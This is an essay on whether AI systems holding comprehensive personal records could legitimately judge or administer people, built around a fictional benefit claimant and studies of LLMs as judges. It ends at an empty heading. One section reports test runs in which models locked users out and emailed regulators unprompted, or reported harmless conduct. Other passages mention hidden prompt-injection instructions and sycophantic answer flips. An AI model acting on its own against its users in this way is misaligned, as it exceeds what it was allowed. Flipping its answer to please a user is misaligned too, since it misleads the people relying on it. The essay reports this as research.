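# Could an AI that holds the record of human activity legitimately judge or administer people?

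## What would it mean for an AI to judge or administer people from a full record?

An AI system judges or administers people when its output decides, or helps decide, what a court or public office does to them, such as whether a charge succeeds, whether a pension continues or what goes into an official file. A more ambitious version also gives the system a comprehensive record, meaning linked data that covers most of what most people do, including payments, movements, messages, health and dealings with the state, and that an operator can search by person. Public offices mostly work with far less. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can check a claimant's earnings against tax data. According to a 2025 DWP factsheet, it relies on claimants to report savings and time abroad honestly, whereas an office with a comprehensive record would seldom need to ask.

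Using an AI to judge or administer people from a full record raises three questions: whether it decides well, whether it has the right to decide, and whether anyone can correct it. These are separate questions, though people often try to settle one by answering another. A system could get nearly every case right without having the right to decide any of them, and a parliament could properly authorise a system that decides badly. In either case, people might or might not be able to correct its mistakes.

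### A benefit claim as the running example

Ruth, a fictional claimant, receives a benefit that the law denies, with some exceptions, to anyone who has more than £16,000 in savings or has moved abroad. The state accuses her of breaking both rules. The system already holds records of her payments, movements and messages. They show £19,000 in an account in her name since March, a flight to Spain in May with no flight back, and a message telling her sister that she "basically lives here now". But the money may belong to her late mother's estate, Ruth may have come home by ferry, and the message may be a joke.

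Most of this is close to British practice. The £16,000 limit is the real one for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and a law of December 2025 lets DWP send banks notices requiring them to flag claimants' accounts that appear to break such limits. The government confirmed in a written answer of 2 November 2026 that it had issued the first notices and expected to reach nearly all of the relevant caseload (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Ruth's messages are the invented part. The bank power does not even cover what claimants spend their money on, and DWP can fine a bank that shares too much.

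### Six acts between a record and a rule

An AI "judging from the record" can involve six different acts. Holding the record means storing Ruth's bank balances and flights. Searching it means picking her out because an account exceeds the limit. Finding facts means concluding that the money is hers and that she lives in Spain. Someone must also choose the rule, apply it (which includes asking whether an exception covers her), and impose a consequence, such as stopping her payments or demanding money back.

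In 2025, a search of records proved a poor substitute for a finding of fact when the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used Home Office travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. The data record intended trips, which people sometimes cancel. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reported that one mother's record showed a flight on a day when she was in hospital with sepsis. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that, of the matches HMRC investigated in its first full rollout, it confirmed 38% as ineligible. Another 59% turned out to be eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. The true share of ineligible claimants may be somewhat higher, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

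HMRC also imposed the consequence before establishing the facts. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and only then asked for evidence. Since March 2026 claimants have had a month to reply first. HMRC, rather than Parliament, also chose some of the rules. In the pilot, it had removed people whose payroll records showed continuing work in Britain before anyone contacted them. The National Audit Office found that HMRC dropped this step for the rollout at an operational level, largely because it was short of experienced staff. That decision affected whose payments stopped, although no statute had changed.

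The law sometimes deliberately separates the power to check people's information from the power to act on it. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations* that the 2025 Act provides one kind of notice for checking eligibility and a different instrument, the direct deduction order, for taking money out of an account.

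### A scale of authority

How much authority a system has depends on which of these acts it performs and whether a human can undo the result. An advisory system informs a human who decides, while a binding system's output takes effect unless someone overturns it. These two roles expand into a five-level scale, and the system may hold the same record at every level.

| Level | Searches | Finds facts and applies the rule | Imposes the consequence | Chooses the rule |
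|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | System | Official or judge | Official or judge | Legislature |
| Adviser | System | System proposes, human decides | Official or judge | Legislature |
| Decision with human appeal | System | System, then a human if the person appeals | System, unless an appeal succeeds | Legislature |
| Final decision | System | System | System | Legislature |
| Rule-maker | System | System | System | System |

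If the system is used only as a search tool, it shows an official Ruth's bank balance, her flight and her message. The official then telephones her and hears about the estate and the ferry.

As an adviser, it also states that Ruth has probably moved abroad and recommends ending the benefit. The move from one level to the next is easy to miss because the same software often does both jobs. Under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission would assess as a whole any court software that both searches past decisions and drafts text for the final ruling, since its combined outputs may materially influence the result. New York's courts draw the line slightly later. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that an advisory committee there concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. DWP makes a similar promise for its bank checks,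 saying that it will make no decision on the bank's information alone and that a human will be involved in every decision that follows. The human's contribution depends on how often he or she departs from the advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and found that the advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, though we can infer little from this about a benefits office with thousands of files to clear.

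At the third level the system itself stops Ruth's money, and she can appeal to a human tribunal. In Britain, Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* already lets a computer make a benefit decision, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's *Social Security Guide*, from Services Australia, lists a comparable provision. The British section presumes human responsibility, as the barristers' magazine Counsel pointed out, and Parliament passed it long before language models existed. Ruth must now act herself, and if she misses the letter or cannot work out what evidence would help, the machine's decision stands. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could ease this burden by explaining the decision and the steps of an appeal to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The paper adds the condition that the explanation must give the actual reasons,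 not a story composed afterwards to discourage appeals.

If the system's decision is final, no human can change the outcome for Ruth. She may be able to put her case again, but only to the system. The AI Act's preamble rejects this level for courts. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, AI may support a judge, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

A rule-maker could lower the savings limit for everybody, or use Ruth's record to set a limit just for her. The legal scholar Christoph Engel expects a milder shift toward individual rules even where humans still write the rules. His *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI makes much more specific rules possible, which moves power from the administrators who apply general rules to the people who design detailed ones. If a rule is so specific that it applies to only one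 person, it becomes hard to distinguish from a verdict on that person.

### Judicial and administrative authority

Ruth's case involves two kinds of public power. Judicial authority is the power to settle a dispute or charge about a particular person by finding facts, applying law and issuing a binding decision. A court that tries Ruth for fraud and the tribunal that hears her appeal both use it. Administrative authority is the power to run public programmes and registers, for example by granting or refusing payments, or by correcting, sealing or acting on a person's file. The office uses it when it stops her payments, and would use it if it sealed the file after clearing her.

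Real institutions mix judging and administering. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) recounts that American administrative law starts from the premise that Congress can create agencies that both make rules and adjudicate cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists public benefits and the administration of justice as separate fields in which an AI system may count as high-risk under EU law. The distinction still matters, because an argument that works for one kind of authority may fail for the other. A criminal conviction marks a person in a way that a suspended payment does not. Administration reaches far more people, most of whom never see a judge. Child Benefit alone goes to about 6.9 million families.

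### Power, authority and legitimacy

Anyone who can stop Ruth's money has power over her, including a hacker who breaks into the payment system. Authority requires more than power, and philosophers disagree about how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three ideas of authority. In the weakest, the state is merely justified in issuing and enforcing its orders. In the second, its orders create duties, so Ruth ought to repay the money because the office told her to. In the strongest, the state also has a right to rule, which other people must respect.

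The same entry distinguishes authority over what to believe from authority over what to do. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe she is ill but leaves the choice of treatment to her. A speed limit gives drivers a reason to slow down. An advisory system could at most have authority over what people believe. Once its decisions are binding, it also needs authority over what people do, and being right about Ruth's ferry does not obviously give it that authority.

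*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, by Buchanan and Keohane, distinguishes two senses of legitimacy, and many writers follow it. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if most people think it does. Political philosophers usually mean the normative sense, while the sociologist Max Weber used the sociological one.

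The two senses can diverge. A public might accept an AI tribunal that nobody had any right to set up, or reject a good one. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who uses the sociological sense, argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. He points to social media, where platforms widened access to speech while users asked why a few firms should set the terms. A survey that finds the public content with machine judges is therefore evidence of acceptance, but it leaves open whether the machines have any right to judge.

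### Legitimacy by source and by results

Power can seem rightful because of where it comes from or because of what it achieves. Political scientists call the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, is strict about the first. An official who interferes with someone's freedom or property needs a statute that permits it, and must hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back to parliament and so to the voters. Advocates of output legitimacy developed the idea to defend the European Union, whose institutions had a weaker link to voters but had created a common market.

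A computer can have a source in this sense. The machine that stops Ruth's benefit has one under the 1998 Act, because Parliament passed the section and a named kind of officer answers for the machine's operation. A system that people began to obey because it turned out to be better than the officers would not have one.

In a laboratory experiment, Engel and two colleagues tested which of the two kinds of legitimacy people care about. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the organisation chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a voting scheme gave them, the more they paid to be in it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. But the vote was largely a way to get the outcome they wanted, because most believed, correctly, that other voters would pick organisations they also liked.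 The results are therefore not clear support for input legitimacy. The participants were also mostly students, the stakes were small, and the experiment measures only what makes power seem rightful. Theories of legitimacy disagree about whether good results can ever create a right to rule, with or without consent, and no experiment can settle that question.

Later writers added throughput legitimacy, which concerns how an authority makes and applies its rules. It includes contestation, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it before someone who can change it. It also includes accountability, which means that others can see what a decision-maker does, and that the decision-maker must justify it to someone and can face consequences for it. Ruth's appeal gives her contestation, but it may restore her payments without holding anyone accountable for the mistake.

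### The attraction and the worry

A full record is attractive because it could let a state apply its own rules evenly. Governments fail to carry out many of their rules, and Engel notes that this failure often hurts some groups more than others and makes honest people less willing to comply. Once the relevant part of life leaves digital traces, a government can check compliance cheaply and could enforce its rules almost perfectly. DWP expects its bank checks alone to identify between 50,000 and 100,000 overpayments a year. With a comprehensive record, two claimants in the same position would get the same answer, within minutes and at almost no cost. The ferry ticket would clear Ruth before anyone wrote to her. The same kind of search that found her savings would find a minister's undeclared income just as easily.

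The worry is a single body that knows everything about everyone and that nobody can remove. Republican political theory calls life under such a body domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it ever does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that, on this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest what it does. The record makes this worse, since the system that decides Ruth's claim would also hold the messages of the judge who might hear her appeal, the journalist who might report it and the members of parliament who might vote to switch the system off. If nobody could switch it off, the values it started with might stay in force long after people had changed their minds.

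## How much of this authority do machines already have?

Software already makes binding decisions about people's taxes and benefits, usually by applying fixed rules to a few items of data. Courts have been more cautious. The rules they published in 2026 limit AI to searching and advising, although they disagree about where searching ends and advising begins.

### What judges may delegate

Judges began consulting chatbots before most courts had rules about it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, traces the practice to a Colombian judge who used AI to help make a ruling in 2023. A year later, US federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom began asking AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Schneier and Sanders suspect that the known examples are a small share of the total,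 since judges may not have to disclose that they use AI.

Under joint guidelines for Quebec's courts, judges may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, the kind that composes text, however sophisticated it is, and may not blame the tool for an error. Four chief judges signed the guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August 2026. In March, the newspaper La Presse had reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. The episode created a sense of urgency among judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

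Under the guidelines, a judge may use AI to report what is in a witness's testimony or a document, and in what order, as long as the judge checks the report against the source. Only the judge may decide which parts are relevant or credible. In Ruth's appeal, AI could be used to find every mention of her mother's estate in a document, but not to assess whether the message to her sister was a joke. It could arrange events in a timeline only after the judge had picked them. The judge would also have to remove anything confidential or identifying first, and watch for instructions a party might have hidden in a document to steer the tool. The courts concede in an annex that very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories, so the permitted uses may be narrower than they look.

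The guidelines are firmly worded, but they are recommendations, according to the courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The chief judges wrote them for a period in which no court has an approved AI tool of its own, and expect to revise them. That period may be short. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court's bench, tried out AI agents in their work between December 2025 and March 2026. The pilot's rules, set out in the court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, prohibited automating legal reasoning. Canada's Federal Court has taken a slightly less restrictive position, telling Canadian Lawyer that it would not use automated tools to make rulings without first consulting the public.

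By contrast, India's Supreme Court has proposed requiring every court to look for opportunities to use AI and to give written reasons for refusing a tool (draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, Supreme Court of India, 2026). The court published the draft for comment in June, and a November 2026 article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran on how AI is changing India's courts still described it as a draft.

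The Indian draft allows AI to advise on a judgment or even a sentence, as long as a judge evaluates the question independently. It forbids anyone to reach a judgment, an order or a finding of fact by algorithm alone. It also bans AI scores for flight risk, reoffending, bail and credibility, and any prediction of how a party or witness will behave. No authority could relax these bans, which would rule out one of the most obvious uses of a comprehensive record, forecasting what someone will do next. The duty to check AI output is looser. An officer could skip the check by recording a reason, and administrative tools that a court body had certified as reliable would need no prior check.

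European Union law also permits more than Quebec's courts do. The AI Act classes as high-risk any system meant to help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Such systems are lawful, but their makers must manage the risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. The European Commission includes in this class software that drafts small-claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts. It excludes software that transcribes hearings, assigns cases by workload or builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it. A machine-made timeline that only organised Ruth's flights and payments would therefore fall outside the high-risk class, but in Quebec a judge would first have to choose what went into it.

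The high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Act's statement that the final decision must remain human is in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. For now, Europe excludes machine judges mostly through national constitutions and court procedure.

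Despite Estonia's reputation for having gone further, its Ministry of Justice denied in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) that the public sector had ever had a project to develop an AI judge, or even the ambition. Wired magazine had reported that the ministry asked for an AI to decide small claims, with a human judge able to revise the results, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. The ministry called the story misleading, though it did want to automate procedural steps, including some procedural decisions, to lighten the courts' workload.

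China's courts have gone further than Estonia's in practice. *Robot judge science fiction or near future*, an article on Mondaq by the Estonian law firm Ellex, mentions that AI generates judgments under human oversight in China's internet courts, which hear online disputes. This puts the AI at the adviser level, and official policy keeps it there. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court ruled out AI that decides in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The policy is not evidence of how closely a busy judge reads a draft before signing it.

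### Arbitration by consent

Arbitration looks like an easier place to let AI make binding decisions, because the parties choose who will decide and agree in advance to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, if both sides opt in. The system, which the association trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, summarises the claims, lets the parties check the summary, and drafts an award with reasons. Its role is advisory, because a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

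An arbitrator who lets AI do the work without the parties' agreement risks having the award annulled. On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award that cited nonexistent legal authorities, probably generated by a chatbot. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, reports that Justice Martin Sheehan held that the arbitrator could not delegate the decision to a third party, let alone a language model. Because those parties had chosen a human, the ruling does not settle whether two companies could knowingly choose a machine and bind themselves to its decision. The EU permits AI to assist in arbitration and similar proceedings, but *Recital 61* of the AI Act classes it as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

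### Binding decisions in public offices

Tax and benefit offices gave software binding power long before chatbots existed. Most of that software was hand-coded, meaning that people write its rules instead of having a model learn them from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses benefit administration as its standard example of such systems. In principle, an expert can trace how a hand-coded system reached a result, but thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to follow. Fixed rules can also be unfair in ways that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The paper's example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands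 of welfare recipients, also ran on a simple formula.

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgment. A separate provision lets software assess a tax return unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, which taxpayers can supply by writing an explanation in a designated free-text field. Ruth's case would only partly fit the Section 35a test. A computer can compare £19,000 with £16,000, but someone has to judge whether the money is really hers and whether she lives in Spain.

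For some visitor visas, Canada's immigration department uses software that can approve an applicant's eligibility, while an officer decides whether the person is admissible to the country. The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, so applicants don't have to contest an automated decision against them. A wrong approval can still harm the public.

American health insurance is a more worrying case. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for about thirty million people at public expense, and Schneier and Sanders report that these insurers widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage. A newer federal programme, which started in six states in January 2026, pays vendors whose AI helps to turn down requests for "wasteful" treatment in traditional Medicare. A human clinician must review each denial, but the payment gives vendors a financial reason to build systems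 that lean towards refusal, and a patient would have trouble detecting that in a single case.

### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

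A firm could try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would claim to have decided nothing. The same reasoning would probably apply if an office stopped Ruth's benefit because of a fraud score that its staff almost always followed, and the law would then treat the score itself as a decision.

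The court added a duty to explain in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the applicant was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

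Article 22 restrains companies more than it restrains parliaments, because a parliament can authorise automated decisions by statute. Britain, where Ruth lives, has moved away from the European model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as people are told about them, can respond and can get a human to intervene. It keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records.

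### How full the records are

Most of the binding systems described above use narrow records. A German tax computer has access to a person's wages but not their messages. But several governments and companies hold parts of what a comprehensive record would contain.

Estonia's government links its registers more thoroughly than most. Agencies keep separate databases for areas such as population, tax, property and health, and query one another through a shared exchange layer called X-Road. The law forbids them to set up more than one database to collect the same data, so an office that needs someone's address fetches it from the agency that already has it. The exchange logs queries, and for many of their records, Estonians can check online which institutions have looked at them. Someone could assemble a full picture of one person, but they would have to do it register by register and would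 leave a record of their queries.

The United States is attempting something closer to a merger of government records. An executive order of March 2025 directed federal agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records, with the stated aim of stopping waste and fraud, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The immigration service has since connected its citizenship-checking system to Social Security records, which allows states to check voters in bulk. In the same year, immigration enforcement asked the tax agency for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. A federal judge ruled in November 2025 that this sharing was unlawful. The government wanted to use addresses given for tax purposes to enforce immigration law, and this kind of reuse is how separate files usually become a record of a person's life.

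AI companies hold personal details that no government register contains, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and grudges, often in more detail than they would tell a doctor. Users cannot be sure that a deleted conversation is gone. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. That duty ended for new chats in September, but the court later required the company to hand over 20 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, as evidence. Police can also obtain data about individual users. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first US warrant asking OpenAI for information about a user on the basis of their prompts.

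### When a company reports its users

AI companies also pass information to the police without a warrant. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, which forwards it to the police. But companies largely set their own rules for reporting threats of violence.

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company handles conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others. Software flags the conversations, and a small team of trained reviewers reads them and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

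A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raised doubts about OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. A lower threshold may catch the next attacker, but it will also send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting. People outside the company can't easily work out how often each happens, because the public sees neither the reports nor the cases that reviewers set aside.

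This authority is modest, but a private firm exercises several parts of it at once. OpenAI chose the threshold, its software searched the record, and its staff made the first finding of fact. The firm imposed the ban itself and left any other consequences to the police.

### When a model reports wrongdoing by itself

Humans made the reports in the cases above, but since 2025 researchers have also tested whether AI models will report wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such behaviour in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Testers gave Claude Opus 4 simulated company files containing evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools such as email, and an instruction to act boldly or take initiative. In some runs the model locked users out of systems or wrote to the press and the authorities. In one example it found falsified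 clinical trial data and emailed US regulators. No real person received these messages, and Anthropic noted that ordinary use rarely combines such instructions with such access.

Other companies' models also report misconduct. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested models in various staged misconduct scenarios and found that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. Prompting the model to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did a detailed workflow with more tools, which gave the model other things to do. Reporting that depends this much on the wording of the instructions would be a poor basis for law enforcement, since two employees who did the same thing could be treated differently because their employers had set up the software differently.

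Anthropic found a more basic problem when it released Petri, an automated testing tool, in October 2025. Models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company discharging clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to typical features of a scandal, such as secret memos and a worried insider, without checking whether anyone was being hurt. A model of this kind would find many such features in a comprehensive record, including Ruth's one-way flight and untouched £19,000.

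### Which levels are occupied

On the five-level scale, machines hold the lower levels almost everywhere and the third level only in administration.

| Level | Courts and arbitration | Public administration |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Occupied: transcription, legal research, finding passages | Occupied: matching of bank, tax and travel data |
| Adviser | Occupied: draft judgments in China, draft awards in US arbitration | Occupied: reviews of requests for medical treatment |
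| Decision with human appeal | No confirmed case | Occupied: some benefit and tax decisions |
| Final decision | Empty | Empty in law |
| Rule-maker | Empty | Empty |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Some machines already reach the fourth level in practice, because many people never appeal, as Ruth might not have if she had missed the letter. AI has also begun to draft rules, though it cannot enact them. Schneier and Sanders mention a 2023 Brazilian law written entirely by AI, but elected councillors still had to vote for it.

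No known system combines a high level of authority with a full record. The software that can stop a payment has access to only a few facts about each person, while the companies and agencies with the richest records mostly use them to search, flag and advise. Connecting the two would take little new technology. British law already allows computers to make benefit decisions and allows checks on bank accounts, and little more than the Department for Work and Pensions' promise of human involvement prevents the two from being combined.

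## How well do AI systems decide legal cases?

In experiments comparing AI models with human judges, the models followed clear legal rules more consistently but were also more rigid when a rule conflicted with fairness. In close cases, their answers can depend on which side has the better advocate or whose argument comes first. Most of these experiments supplied the facts and asked only for a decision, so they provide little evidence of how well an AI would establish facts itself, such as where someone lives.

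### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on human judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, two law professors, had about thirty US federal judges decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. In theory, precedent should affect a judge's decision and sympathy should not. MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) reports that the precedent, which was weak, had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. The judges did not mention those characteristics in their written reasons.

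In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then reworded the instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

### A car accident and the meaning of "correct"

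In a later experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while a group of 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models made no mistakes, while the judges disagreed with one another and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

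The human figure comes from an earlier study, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024). Each judge had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious claim for damages after a car accident. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in another, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. The choice mattered because one of the two laws appeared to cap the damages.

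Some judges had to apply Wyoming's fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived. About 77% of the judges given the fixed rule followed it, but fewer than half of those given the standard reached the result the researchers expected.

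A decision therefore counted as "correct" if it matched the researchers' reading of the law. Posner and Saran kept that definition so they could compare their results with the earlier ones, but they accept that a judge who departs from that reading isn't always acting lawlessly. A standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who weighed the connections and chose the state of the accident may have been using it. The 52% figure reflects both such judgements and plain mistakes. The comparison under the fixed rule, 77% against 100%, is fairer because that rule left the judges little to weigh.

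Even that gap may overstate how badly judges perform in real courts. Klerman and Spamann suggest that the law constrains judges less when no appeal or public scrutiny enforces it, and the experiment had neither. The problem may also have been easier for the AI because law schools teach choice of law in accident cases with standard examples, many of which are probably in its training data.

### When a rule conflicts with justice

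Suppose Ruth's £19,000 did belong to her, but only for nine days, before she spent most of it on her mother's funeral. The rule would deny her the benefit for those nine days, and many officials would look for a way around it. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied conflicts of this kind in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They gave short written cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared their answers with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

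The humans balanced the rule against the justice of the case, while the models mostly followed whichever of the two the researchers told them to and disregarded the other. Supplying precedents or requiring reasons changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than the humans.

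In a benefits office, this would give whoever wrote the instructions a great deal of power. One sentence at the top of the prompt could determine whether thousands of people in Ruth's position lost their money. A human official given the same instruction would probably still make some exceptions.

Katz also tested how GPT-4o handles contracts when one side falls on hard times. People sometimes give up part of what the contract entitles them to and share the loss, but GPT-4o almost never did so and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right, according to *AI and the Law*, Katz's research page at Bar-Ilan University.

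The models' great advantage is consistency. Katz and Zamir found much less unexplained variation in the models' decisions than in humans'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less. Defendants have good reason to want consistency, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is available. But a consistent system also repeats its errors. If one official in ten misreads the savings rule, most claimants are unaffected, whereas an AI that misreads it will make the same mistake with everyone.

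### The stronger advocate

In a contested appeal, both sides would also try to persuade the AI judge. A judge has to be open to argument, or hearing both sides would be pointless, but shouldn't simply reward the better advocate. The department might send an experienced lawyer, while Ruth might have only notes from a free chatbot. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much such a mismatch matters.

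Suttle and Lillis chose 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, so that competent lawyers could defend either result. Four AI models of varying ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then decided the cases after reading the facts and one argument from each side. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored the arguments.

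All twenty judges favoured the stronger advocates, who typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two sides' arguments. In a separate test, they had each judge decide without arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result.

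| AI judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order is swapped | Answer changes after a one-sided argument | Same, when also shown its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without extended reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
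| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the five models in the table, was the worst judge, even though the first column shows that it favoured the stronger advocate least. The other columns show that it was close to guessing. Its result changed more often than not when the two sides swapped places, and it was swayed by most one-sided arguments. It probably favoured the stronger advocate less than the others did because it couldn't tell which argument was stronger. The first column alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing software for a court.

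The large commercial models did much better. Gemini's 11% may be little more than ordinary randomness, since it gave its less usual answer about as often when it saw no arguments. Claude rarely changed its answer when it saw only the opposing argument, but did so more than half the time when the conversation also showed its earlier answer and the argument came as a reply from the user. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. This would matter most when the AI is an adviser. An official who disliked its view of Ruth's case could object, get the opposite view, and record that the system agreed.

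No human judges decided the cases from the same pairs of arguments, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI judges are easier to sway than human ones. It's also unclear how much of the stronger advocates' success came from better legal points and how much from better prose. To find out, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued, which should have helped the weaker advocates catch up on substance. The gap between advocates narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but the change wasn't statistically significant for any of them. If the stronger advocates won mainly through style, people who can afford better software will have an undeserved advantage, as people who can afford better lawyers already do.

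### Changing the question or the model

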